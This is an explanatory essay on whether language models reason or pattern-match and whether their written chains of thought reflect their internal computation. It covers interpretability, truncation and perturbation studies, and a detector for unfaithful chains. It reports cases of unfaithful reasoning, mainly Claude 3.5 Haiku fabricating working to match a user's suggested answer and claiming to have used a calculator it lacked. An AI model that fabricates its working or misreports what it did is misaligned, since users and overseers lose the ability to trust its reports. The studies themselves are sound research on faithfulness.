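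This is better evidence for pattern matching than a general fall in accuracy, because the wrong answer has a specific explanation. In schoolbook problems, almost every number is needed for the answer, and "but five of them" usually introduces a subtraction. A model that had learned to subtract in such cases would answer 185. However, a child might make the same mistake for the same reason, and the main experiments had no human comparison group.

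Later studies have tried to separate the possible causes. *GSM-Symbolic* could not distinguish the effect of a misleading clause from the effect of an extra number. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) pairs each misleading clause with a harmless one that contains the same number, so if models do worse with the misleading clause, its meaning must be the cause. The study found that padding a problem with harmless text lowered accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points, so extra length alone does little harm.

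Stronger models seem less easily distracted. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, in increasing strengths, to 100 problems. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o mini collapsed when given distracting context, and the stronger ones mostly coped with changes in format and wording. Some weakness remains, at least in models from 2025. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested 14 models on reworked versions of GSM8K. xAI's Grok 3 lost between 1% and 14% of its accuracy and GPT-4.1 between 3% and 12%, depending on how strictly the researchers filtered the new problems. At the most lenient setting, Grok 3's loss could have been due to chance.

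### Larger puzzles

Another way to look for pattern matching is to make a problem larger without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and a short rule determines each move. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. On puzzles too large for them to solve, the models also wrote fewer tokens instead of more. Many readers took this to show that the models had never learned the rule.

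Critics replied that the test measured how much a model can write. Solving the puzzle with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, and listing them all could exceed a model's output limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several of the models for a program that prints the moves for fifteen discs. They wrote these programs with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though the author describes the test as preliminary.

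The original team replied that the failures came well before any length limit. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten discs it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. They also removed the problems with more than twelve discs.

That reply rules out the length limit as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the models lacked the rule. A model that makes each move correctly 99.7% of the time will finish a list of 255 moves without error less than half the time. A person copying out the moves by hand would presumably make mistakes too. The successful programs don't prove much either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could reproduce a correct program from its training data.

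The second disputed puzzle involves pairs of people who must cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the original experiments had asked models to solve impossible puzzles, because there is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The revised paper keeps only the solvable sizes and reports that models mostly fail from three pairs upwards, where the solution is far shorter than the move lists the same models could produce for the Tower of Hanoi. The difference could be due to unfamiliarity, or to difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi allows a simple decision at every move, while planning puzzles can require a search through many possibilities.

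### Controlling what a model has seen

All these tests are limited because outsiders don't know what is in a commercial model's training data and can only guess which problems are familiar. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks, so the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data. They then tested the models on new tasks, problem lengths and prompt formats. Written reasoning worked on material like the training data but broke down as the differences grew, which led the researchers to call it "a brittle mirage".

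Control over training is an advantage, but it makes the results harder to apply to large models. A small model trained on a few artificial tasks gains little by learning anything more general than those tasks. A model trained on much of the internet gets examples of the same methods applied to thousands of subjects, and may do better by learning the methods than by storing every case. The experiment shows that a model can write convincing steps without having a general method, but it can't show how often large models do this.

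### Problems without a published solution

Most of these tests are now out of date. By September 2026, AI systems were solving research problems that had no published solution, including some in the FrontierMath Erdős set. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this set of problems posed by Paul Erdős to test models. A model can't have copied a solution that wasn't in its training data. An old paper may occasionally contain a solution that everyone has overlooked, but that is unlikely to explain every case.

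The new proofs may well consist of familiar parts, as someone who thinks that models match patterns can still argue. Most proofs by mathematicians also combine known theorems and techniques, and the hard part is finding which ones to use and how to fit them together. If pattern matching includes finding a new combination that works, it includes much of what people mean by reasoning in mathematics, and the claim that models match patterns can't be refuted because it no longer rules anything out.

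A narrower claim can still be tested. Systems might succeed mainly on open problems that yield to standard techniques, and fail on equally short problems that need an unfamiliar idea. They might also be much less reliable when someone uses unusual notation to restate a problem they have solved. A system could prove a new theorem and still be misled by an irrelevant detail, such as the size of Oliver's kiwis. A list of solved problems can't settle these questions, because it leaves out the failed attempts and doesn't show how the same system handles small changes.

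The results are harder to reconcile with the more pessimistic predictions of 2023. Dziri and colleagues expected transformers to fail at long chains of unfamiliar steps, but their prediction applied to models used on their own, and they suggested adding planning and repeated refinement. A reasoning model does some of this in its chain of thought when it tries several approaches and corrects its mistakes.

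### People make similar mistakes

Arguments that models match patterns often assume that people reason in some more principled way. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this assumption by giving 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday situations. In one question, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the task is to decide whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. The answer is north, since turning around doesn't move anything. Both people and models did somewhat better when the object was a distant city such as Milwaukee than when it was something nearby such as a painting.

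People got 71% of the questions right. The model whose answers best matched theirs, a version of Google's Gemma 4, tended to get the same types of question wrong (the correlation across types was 0.89). When people in another group were shown questions they had already got wrong, they tended to get them wrong again, and some wrote justifications for their answers, so the human errors were not just lapses of attention.

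Small changes to a question could greatly change people's answers. When people were told that the coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the question mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% correctly said that the stew gets colder. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people respond to the whole scene a question brings to mind, not just to the question's logical form. Another explanation is that people read the stew question differently. When nearly everyone gives the same "wrong" answer, they may be assuming that the stove was mentioned for a reason, just as a pupil assumes that the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason.

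The researchers then looked inside the models for the source of the resemblance. Attention in each layer is split into several heads, which work in parallel. The researchers changed a question either in a way that should alter the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", or in a way that should not, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain". They copied one head's activations from the changed question into a run on the original and measured the effect on the answer. This let them separate heads that respond mainly to the abstract relation from those that respond mainly to the particular objects.

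The models contained both heads that respond to particular objects and heads that respond to abstract relations. Switching off the object heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. Switching off the object heads also lowered the models' accuracy more, though the evidence for that was weaker. So the human-like answers depended on content-sensitive processing. The experiment can't show that the same is true of human brains, and it covers short questions that the models answered without a long chain of thought.

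The best models in the study resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, well above the human average. The researchers suggest that these models have learned more suitable abstractions for the task rather than stopped matching patterns, but they could not examine the models' activations. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) found a similar overlap in formal logic, where the syllogisms that Google's PaLM 2 models struggled with were a subset of those that people find difficult.

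### What would tell them apart

Failing on an unfamiliar version of a problem doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning. People often fail in the same way when a problem's content changes, and most of us wouldn't conclude from this that they aren't reasoning.

Pattern matching and reasoning also overlap. "If A then B; A; therefore B" is a pattern, and someone who recognises it and fills in the blanks has made a valid inference. Patterns differ in how widely they apply, from one that works only for glasses falling off tables, which is close to a memory, to one that works for any A and B, which is a rule of logic. Much of the evidence suggests that both people and models often rely on patterns between these extremes, which work for most everyday subjects but fail on strange ones.

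A good experiment would therefore vary only how familiar a problem is, keeping the number of steps, the size of the numbers and the length of the text the same. It would include people for comparison, and ideally models whose training data the researchers know. It would also record which wrong answers a model gives, because relying on a familiar pattern tends to produce the answer that would be right in the familiar case, whereas applying a general method carelessly produces scattered errors. Researchers can also look for the method in a model's activations, as some have done by tracing circuits for arithmetic.

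The fifty-minute hour meets most of these conditions. If a model adds times equally well whether an hour has 50, 60 or 70 minutes, it has a general method for adding times, whatever we call it. If it keeps answering 11:05, it has learned the times rather than a method for adding them. The result would apply only to adding times, since the same model could handle another task differently. The model's chain of thought would not be enough to settle the question, because a model could write "an hour here has 50 minutes", set out a conversion and still take its answer from memory, much as GPT-3 gave correct products after writing out faulty working.

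## The view that the real work happens in the activations

When GPT-3 made errors in its written multiplication but still gave the correct product, some computation inside the network produced the right digits without appearing in the text. On the view that models reason mainly in their activations, this is an extreme case of what normally happens, because a chain of thought can show only part of what the model computes.

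### Many routes at once

The strongest argument for this view is that all the attention heads and neurons in a transformer layer work at the same time, and many of them contribute to the same token. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model solving 24 ÷ 3 may recall the answer as a fact, recognise 24 from the eight times table and work out the division, all in one pass. If it then writes that it first checked how many times 3 goes into 24, it describes at most one of these routes, and perhaps not the one that most influenced the answer.

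If one route through the network is blocked, another can also take over. Researchers call this the Hydra effect. For example, when researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. A written step can therefore describe a real route that the model does not need.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that most of this evidence comes from small models and may not carry over perfectly to larger ones. Parallel computation also shows only that a chain of thought must be incomplete, which is true of every description of a complicated process. Ordinary prose can still describe two things happening at once, as any recipe does. Barez and colleagues want a faithful chain to disclose all the relevant causes of the answer, but they don't require it to match the internal computation one to one. Finding out whether a chain omits anything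 important requires looking at the activations.

### How researchers trace a computation

One way to study a model's activations is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps the model took from one prompt to one token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic and describe it in *Circuit Tracing*.

They begin by replacing the model's neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They train a second network to reproduce what the neurons in each layer put out, using new units called features. The training minimises

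Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (a penalty on active features),

where y is the neurons' real output in a layer, ŷ is the reconstruction, the sum runs over the layers, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps most features silent at any moment, so each one tends to respond to something a person can name. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. One might respond to Texas, for example, and another might make the model more likely to name a capital city.

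The substitute is imperfect. When the researchers used features in place of neurons in a small 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, that make up the difference. They also hold fixed which earlier tokens the model attends to, and how it rescales its activations. The substitute then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

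effect = (activity of the first feature) × (strength of the connection).

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the parts that contribute little. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to about a tenth, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand to make a readable diagram.

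The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The method misses some computations entirely. Because it holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer back to features on option B but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Nobody can interpret the error nodes either. When a request for malware was partly in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse. The graph also shows only active features, so it can miss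 cases where the outcome depended on one feature suppressing another.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model added 36 and 59 along separate paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another dealt only with the last digits, using features that work like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95. The model never had to carry a 1, because the estimate supplied the tens digit.

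The interventions mostly fitted this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the same tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

They also had the model answer the sum in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues say the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do them through changes to its weights that no text describes.

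The model explained its addition after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce it. The case is therefore limited as evidence against chains of thought, though people often cite it that way. A model that wrote out column addition first might well use what it wrote. The explanation was also partly right, because the model did combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, and only the carrying was invented. A few plain sentences could have described the parallel paths the model used, but it gave the description that people usually give.

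### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar in four other models, all openly available and including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and drawn a more sceptical conclusion. Like Studdiford and Lupyan, they copied activations from one input into a run on another, for example from 21 + 17 into 226 − 68, to find the components that affect the answer. These components accounted for 96% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's performance on such sums. In its middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

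Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers in the problem fell within a certain range. No single rule gives 158, but many rules can together make it the most likely answer if each slightly raises the probability of a set of numbers that includes it. The team matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule and called the collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". They concluded that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor recall memorised answers.

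These findings support both the hidden-computation view and the pattern-matching view, because the model worked out its answers in the activations, without writing any steps, and each neuron responded to a familiar kind of input. They count against the cruder idea that a model looks up whole sums, since small rules can combine to answer sums that were never in the training data.

It is less clear how far a bag of rules differs from a method. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but connected in a definite order, and they propose calling this a graph of heuristics. They also explain why a model needs intermediate steps even for tiny sums. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. A detector for sums of 5 should become active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the input totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, added together, equal those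 for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the feature would also become active for at least one of the sums that don't make 5. The model therefore needs features for particular combinations, such as 6 with 9, before it can have one for the result.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, these combinations also work outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. If the journal's first volume appeared in 1960, the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Because the same rule applies to sums, tables and citations, it is closer to a general method than "heuristic" suggests. Lindsey and colleagues also cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that models add partly by representing numbers as points on a helix and rotating them like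 the hand of a clock.

Nikankin's team and Anthropic's both studied small numbers, up to 1,000 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and up to 99 in Claude. Nikankin's team also traced the components only on sums that the models got right. A set of rules that covers every pair of two-digit numbers gives the same answers as column addition, so the two methods are easier to tell apart on longer numbers, which the rules may not cover but column addition still does.

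### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it could have learned in training that "Austin" tends to follow "capital" and "Dallas". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributed.

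The researchers then suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had memorised the sentence, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that this part of the network is specialised for US states.

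This is good evidence that a model can reason in two steps without writing the first one down, though it doesn't show how many steps a model can take that way. It is weaker evidence that a written explanation would have been misleading. If the model had written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", it would have described the main route accurately and omitted only the shortcut.

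### Working backwards from the user's answer

In the most troubling of the three cases, the model wrote out a chain of thought to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate such a cosine directly, but the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, it had found the 0.8 by working backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get a value that would lead to the user's answer.

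Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new one. They compared this with a problem the model could solve, based on the square root of 0.64. The graph for that problem showed the model finding the square root of 64. Despite some second-guessing, the model kept giving the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

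In another version, with no suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, though the researchers point out that an incomplete graph could have missed one. They think the model was probably guessing.

A reader of the chain with the suggested answer would see an ordinary calculation from the cosine to the result, when the result had determined the cosine. This is much worse than leaving out a shortcut. But while the experiments show why the model wrote 0.8, they don't show whether it then used the written 0.8 to arrive at 4. Barez and colleagues say of what appears to be the same case that the intermediate steps had little effect on the answer, which these experiments don't establish. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion, because the method doesn't trace the causes of attention.

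### Hidden work that can be put into words

In the Dallas case, the model's activations represented Texas although the word was not in the prompt or the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar hidden step when they gave the model a medical question about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and severe pain. The prompt never named pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features that respond to the word were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model recommended asking about appetite instead of disturbed vision. Appetite fits another diagnosis that was also represented in its activations. The steps missing from the text in these cases can all be named in ordinary language.

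Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues pursued this idea in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens, turns the activations at a middle layer into words that the model is inclined to say at that point or later. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, set out how it works. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activations at layer ℓ and token t, and let L be the last layer. The lens first measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer at that token and all later ones:

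J(ℓ) = average over t of Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), summed over t′ ≥ t.

The average also covers many ordinary texts. Multiplying new activations by J(ℓ) converts them into the form used at the last layer, and the model's usual final step then turns them into a probability for each word in its vocabulary. The readings are unstable in the early layers, so the lens is mainly useful from the middle of the network onward.

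If the lens works as intended, it complicates the view that the real work happens in the activations. Barez and colleagues treat the gap between text and computation as a problem of translating parallel activity into sequential prose. But some of the hidden work may already be close to words, in which case the model could have written it down but didn't. In principle, that omission would be easier to fix than a failure of translation.

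The lens alone can't establish this, because it produces words for any input, even a meaningless one. Stronger evidence comes from changing what the activations represent and getting the behaviour we would expect from the lens's output. For example, replacing Texas with California in the activations made the model answer Sacramento.

Wang and colleagues used the lens to build a detector for unfaithful chains. They took pairs of chains written for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and measured how the activations differed at each layer and in each fifth of the chain. The lens converted these differences into words. It associated faithful chains more strongly with words such as "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then labelled new chains based on how strongly their activations matched the words and how the match changed across layers and along the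 chain.

The detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful chains, was about 0.74 across five datasets, compared with about 0.65 for the best competing method and 0.5 for guessing. Its scores ranged from 0.88 on one dataset to 0.62 on a set of hard biomedical questions. The team reports the best-scoring version of its method, which probably overstates the method's accuracy a little, and the language models it used as competing judges were small.

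A larger problem with treating the detector as a view of hidden reasoning is that its activations came from models processing finished chains, most of them written by other models. The models that read the chains were small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. The detector therefore measures how a chain affects a model that reads it, not the computation that produced it. In the dataset where it did best, a chain counted as faithful if it included an admission of relying on a misleading hint, which a model can find in the text. The result suggests that activations help to judge a chain of thought, but it doesn't show that the method detected a model reasoning one way and writing something else. Showing that would require recording the writing model's own activations as it wrote.

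### What would count as the real reason

Attribution graphs record the activations of the model being studied, but so far they support general claims only weakly. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They describe these as proof that certain mechanisms exist and don't claim to know how common they are. The model was also small and from before reasoning models became common. Each graph explains a single token, so a 300-token chain of thought would need 300 graphs.

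For long problems, even a full set of graphs might not show that the activations matter more than the text. In the cups puzzle with two hundred swaps, each graph would show the activations working out the ball's next position from the position the model had just written. The work at each step would happen in the activations but still depend on the text.

A graph is also a selective summary that omits most of the network's activity, and people choose its labels, sometimes wrongly. Ameisen and colleagues at first took the feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They also wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so a box labelled "say 'during'" would be a group of features that the researchers had put together. When they made the same change to the substitute model and the original, the effects were fairly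 similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. If a chain of thought is unfaithful merely because it leaves out or simplifies much of the computation, attribution graphs are unfaithful too.

The most detailed description of a decision doesn't always give the reason for it. A chess player who says she moved her bishop to protect her king may be telling the truth, even if she knows nothing about the neurons involved. Similarly, "Dallas is in Texas" can be a real reason for answering "Austin". Describing the circuits shows how the model represented and used that reason, but doesn't make the reason false.

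In the cosine case, the chain of thought needed to include one ordinary sentence saying that the model chose 0.8 because the user had said 4. The graph revealed the division by 5, but the researchers also got good evidence of the user's influence just by changing the suggested answer, which doesn't require access to the activations.

The addition case is different because the right level of detail depends on what someone wants to know. Someone checking whether 95 is correct can use the model's account of carrying the 1, since the method is sound even though the model didn't use it. The same account would mislead an engineer predicting which sums the model will get wrong, who needs to know about the rough estimate and the table of last digits.

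## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

The cosine example doesn't show whether the model used the written 0.8 to get 4. A researcher could test this by changing the 0.8 to 0.6 and letting the model continue. If it then answers 3, the answer depends on the written step. If it still answers 4, it probably took the 4 straight from the user. Researchers have run many tests like this since 2023.

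### Four ways to tamper with a chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed chains of thought in four ways and examined how this affected the answers.

| Change to the chain | If the results change | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for the answer | The missing steps mattered | The model could already give the answer without them |
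| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model uses what it has written | The model ignores the step, or notices the mistake and corrects it |
| Reword it but keep the meaning | The exact wording matters, perhaps as a hidden code | The ordinary meaning is enough |
| Replace it with rows of dots | Extra forward passes alone affect the answer | The benefit comes from what the steps say |

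One question was about an invented people, the Huhulians, 30% of whom own a TV. Of those owners, 24% own at least four TVs, so 7.2% of all Huhulians do. The researchers changed the 24% in the model's working to 20%. Here the model clearly used the altered step, because it went on to get 6%. That was not one of the options, so it picked 4.67%.

The main model, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained with RLHF, wrote chains of thought averaging four sentences on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. How much its answers depended on these chains varied by task. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Rewording the chains barely changed accuracy, and strings of dots in place of the chains gave no benefit at any length.

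A model's answers can also depend on its written steps when those steps barely improve accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing a chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 43%, yet the answers depended on the chain more than they did in any other question set except the algebra.

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the largest model did. They also tested addition, where they could control the difficulty, and found that the chain affected the answer less for larger models and easier sums. This is probably because a model has less use for written steps when it can do the problem in one pass.

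These results are now history, since the model predates reasoning models and wrote very short chains. The methods are still in use, but each has a weakness. A model that keeps its answer after someone inserts a mistake may have corrected the mistake, as nostalgebraist pointed out. A model that changes its answer may be reacting to text it would never have written. Cutting the chain avoids this second problem, according to *LIFT* (2025), which uses the following measure:

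sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

Here q is the question, a is the answer and r₁ to rₙ are the steps. The score sᵢ is the drop in the answer's log-probability when step i and all later steps are removed. A low score means the earlier steps had already made the answer likely.

How much an answer depends on the written steps also varies with how the model is prompted. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the same kinds of test to a model that split each question into smaller ones. Corrupting these written steps changed the model's answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did.

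### When the answer settles

Cutting off a model's chain of thought after each step shows roughly when the model settles on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) tracked this in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice from a partly written chain.

In forced answering, they stopped the model and made it pick an option immediately. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations. Finally, they had a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and name the option the first model seemed to be heading for. They told Gemini not to solve the question itself and allowed it to reply "N/A".

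When the probe could combine information from all the tokens so far, it predicted R1's final choice on general-knowledge questions 88% of the time, averaged over the length of the chain. A probe that looked at one token at a time was right 32% of the time, and one trained on random labels 28%, close to guessing among four options. The random-label result suggests that the successful probe was reading information already in the activations and not solving the questions itself.

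On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, but the model reading the text could not predict the chain's answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the recall chains "performative" because the models kept writing as if undecided after their answers had settled.

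They measured how fast each method's accuracy rose along the chain and compared the probe's slope with the reader's. For R1, the slopes differed by 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. A difference near zero means that new text helps the probe about as much as it helps the reader, so the answer is forming as the model writes. A large difference means that the probe could detect something earlier than the reader could.

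When the team used forced answers instead of the probe, R1's figures were 0.505 on the recall questions and 0.010 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227 with the probe, so some of its writing on hard questions may have been performative too. The measure also ignores a constant lag, and even on the science questions the probe and forced answers stayed somewhat ahead of the reader. The probe was less accurate on those questions because the team had trained it only on recall questions, but forced answering, which needs no training, gave the same pattern.

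One of the recall questions asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the chain began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

"Performative" may be too harsh a word for this, since someone who is 90% sure of an answer can still have good reason to check it. Stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on the recall questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. The remaining text was mostly redundant, but it did correct a few answers.

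### Changes of mind

Boppana and colleagues tested whether a written "wait" or "aha" marks a real shift by having Gemini label every step where R1 backtracked, had a realisation or reconsidered something. In 215 of R1's 522 recall chains, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Those chains had 0.020 changes of mind per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 0.053 in the confident chains and 0.096 in the rest.

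In one chain, R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. At first it favoured the answer that is correct in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. Around step 38, R1 began writing about the difference between the two versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

This is evidence that changes of mind in the text tend to accompany real uncertainty in the model, though it is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, changes of mind appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief, but steadily confident responses had them at nearly half the rate of the others.

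The timing is also unclear. On recall questions, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this didn't hold on the science questions. In GPT-OSS the text seemed to change first, which would fit with the written doubt helping to cause the shift. These patterns depended heavily on how large a jump the researchers counted and how many steps they looked ahead. So a written "wait" is a reasonable sign that the model had trouble with the question, but not that its answer is changing at that moment.

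### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model commits itself. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded pᵢ, the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

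The researchers tested three open models with 14 to 26 billion parameters on mathematics, logic puzzles and the same graduate-level science questions. Confidence usually jumped instead of climbing steadily. In chains from the smaller GPT-OSS model, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Google's Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its chain, while the smaller GPT-OSS took 43% to 68%.

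Before the boundary, the models would often have given a different answer. In many chains, the small GPT-OSS would at some point have done so with confidence, and these chains were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer. When it tried the same mathematics problem several times, it tended to pass through the same wrong answers. This looks like a real search, in which the text before the boundary helps the model reach its answer.

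After the boundary, the models kept hedging and checking, but their answers hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call this later text "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They tested this by changing some of the numbers in the chains by up to five. Corrupting 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the final answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for the same corruption after it. At 50% corruption, the figures were 27% and 72%.

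The comparison is biased towards the researchers' conclusion. When they corrupted the later text, the model could still read the earlier text, with the correct working in it. When they corrupted the earlier text, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no clean copy of the working. If corrupting half the later numbers changes more than a quarter of the answers, that text does affect them.

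There is also a problem with concluding that the checks are useless, because the researchers find the boundary by looking back from the model's final answer. A check that catches an error and changes the answer will usually fall before the boundary, while one that finds nothing wrong will count as idle text after it. But there is no way to tell which checks will catch an error before the model makes them. Scalena and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that the later text has no function, since it might affect the model's confidence or its replies to follow-up questions.

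They also disagree with Boppana and colleagues about what determines how much of a chain is redundant, finding that it depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. Part of the disagreement is probably because they dropped every chain where the model could answer correctly without writing anything, and Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text on those easy questions.

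### The step that changes the course

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning shows what it could answer at that point, but can miss the step that led it toward the right answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit takes up to four binary digits, so the model first headed for 5 × 4 = 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three digits, so the answer is 19.

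In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430 and used that to work out that the answer was 19. Forcing an answer right after the thirteenth sentence doesn't show that the sentence mattered, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion. Letting the model continue from that point shows that its chance of reaching 19 had risen sharply.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore restarted the model at each sentence and let it finish 100 times. They compared the answers it reached after its original sentence S with those it reached after writing some other sentence T in the same place. They counted only cases where T meant something different (written T ≉ S). The importance of S is then

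D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ],

where A is the answer with S in place, A′ is the answer without it, and D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

By this measure, the sentences that mattered most were those where the model made a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked. Under forced answering, the calculations had mattered most. Both results make sense, because a calculation lets the model answer, but its result may be almost inevitable once the model has planned to do it.

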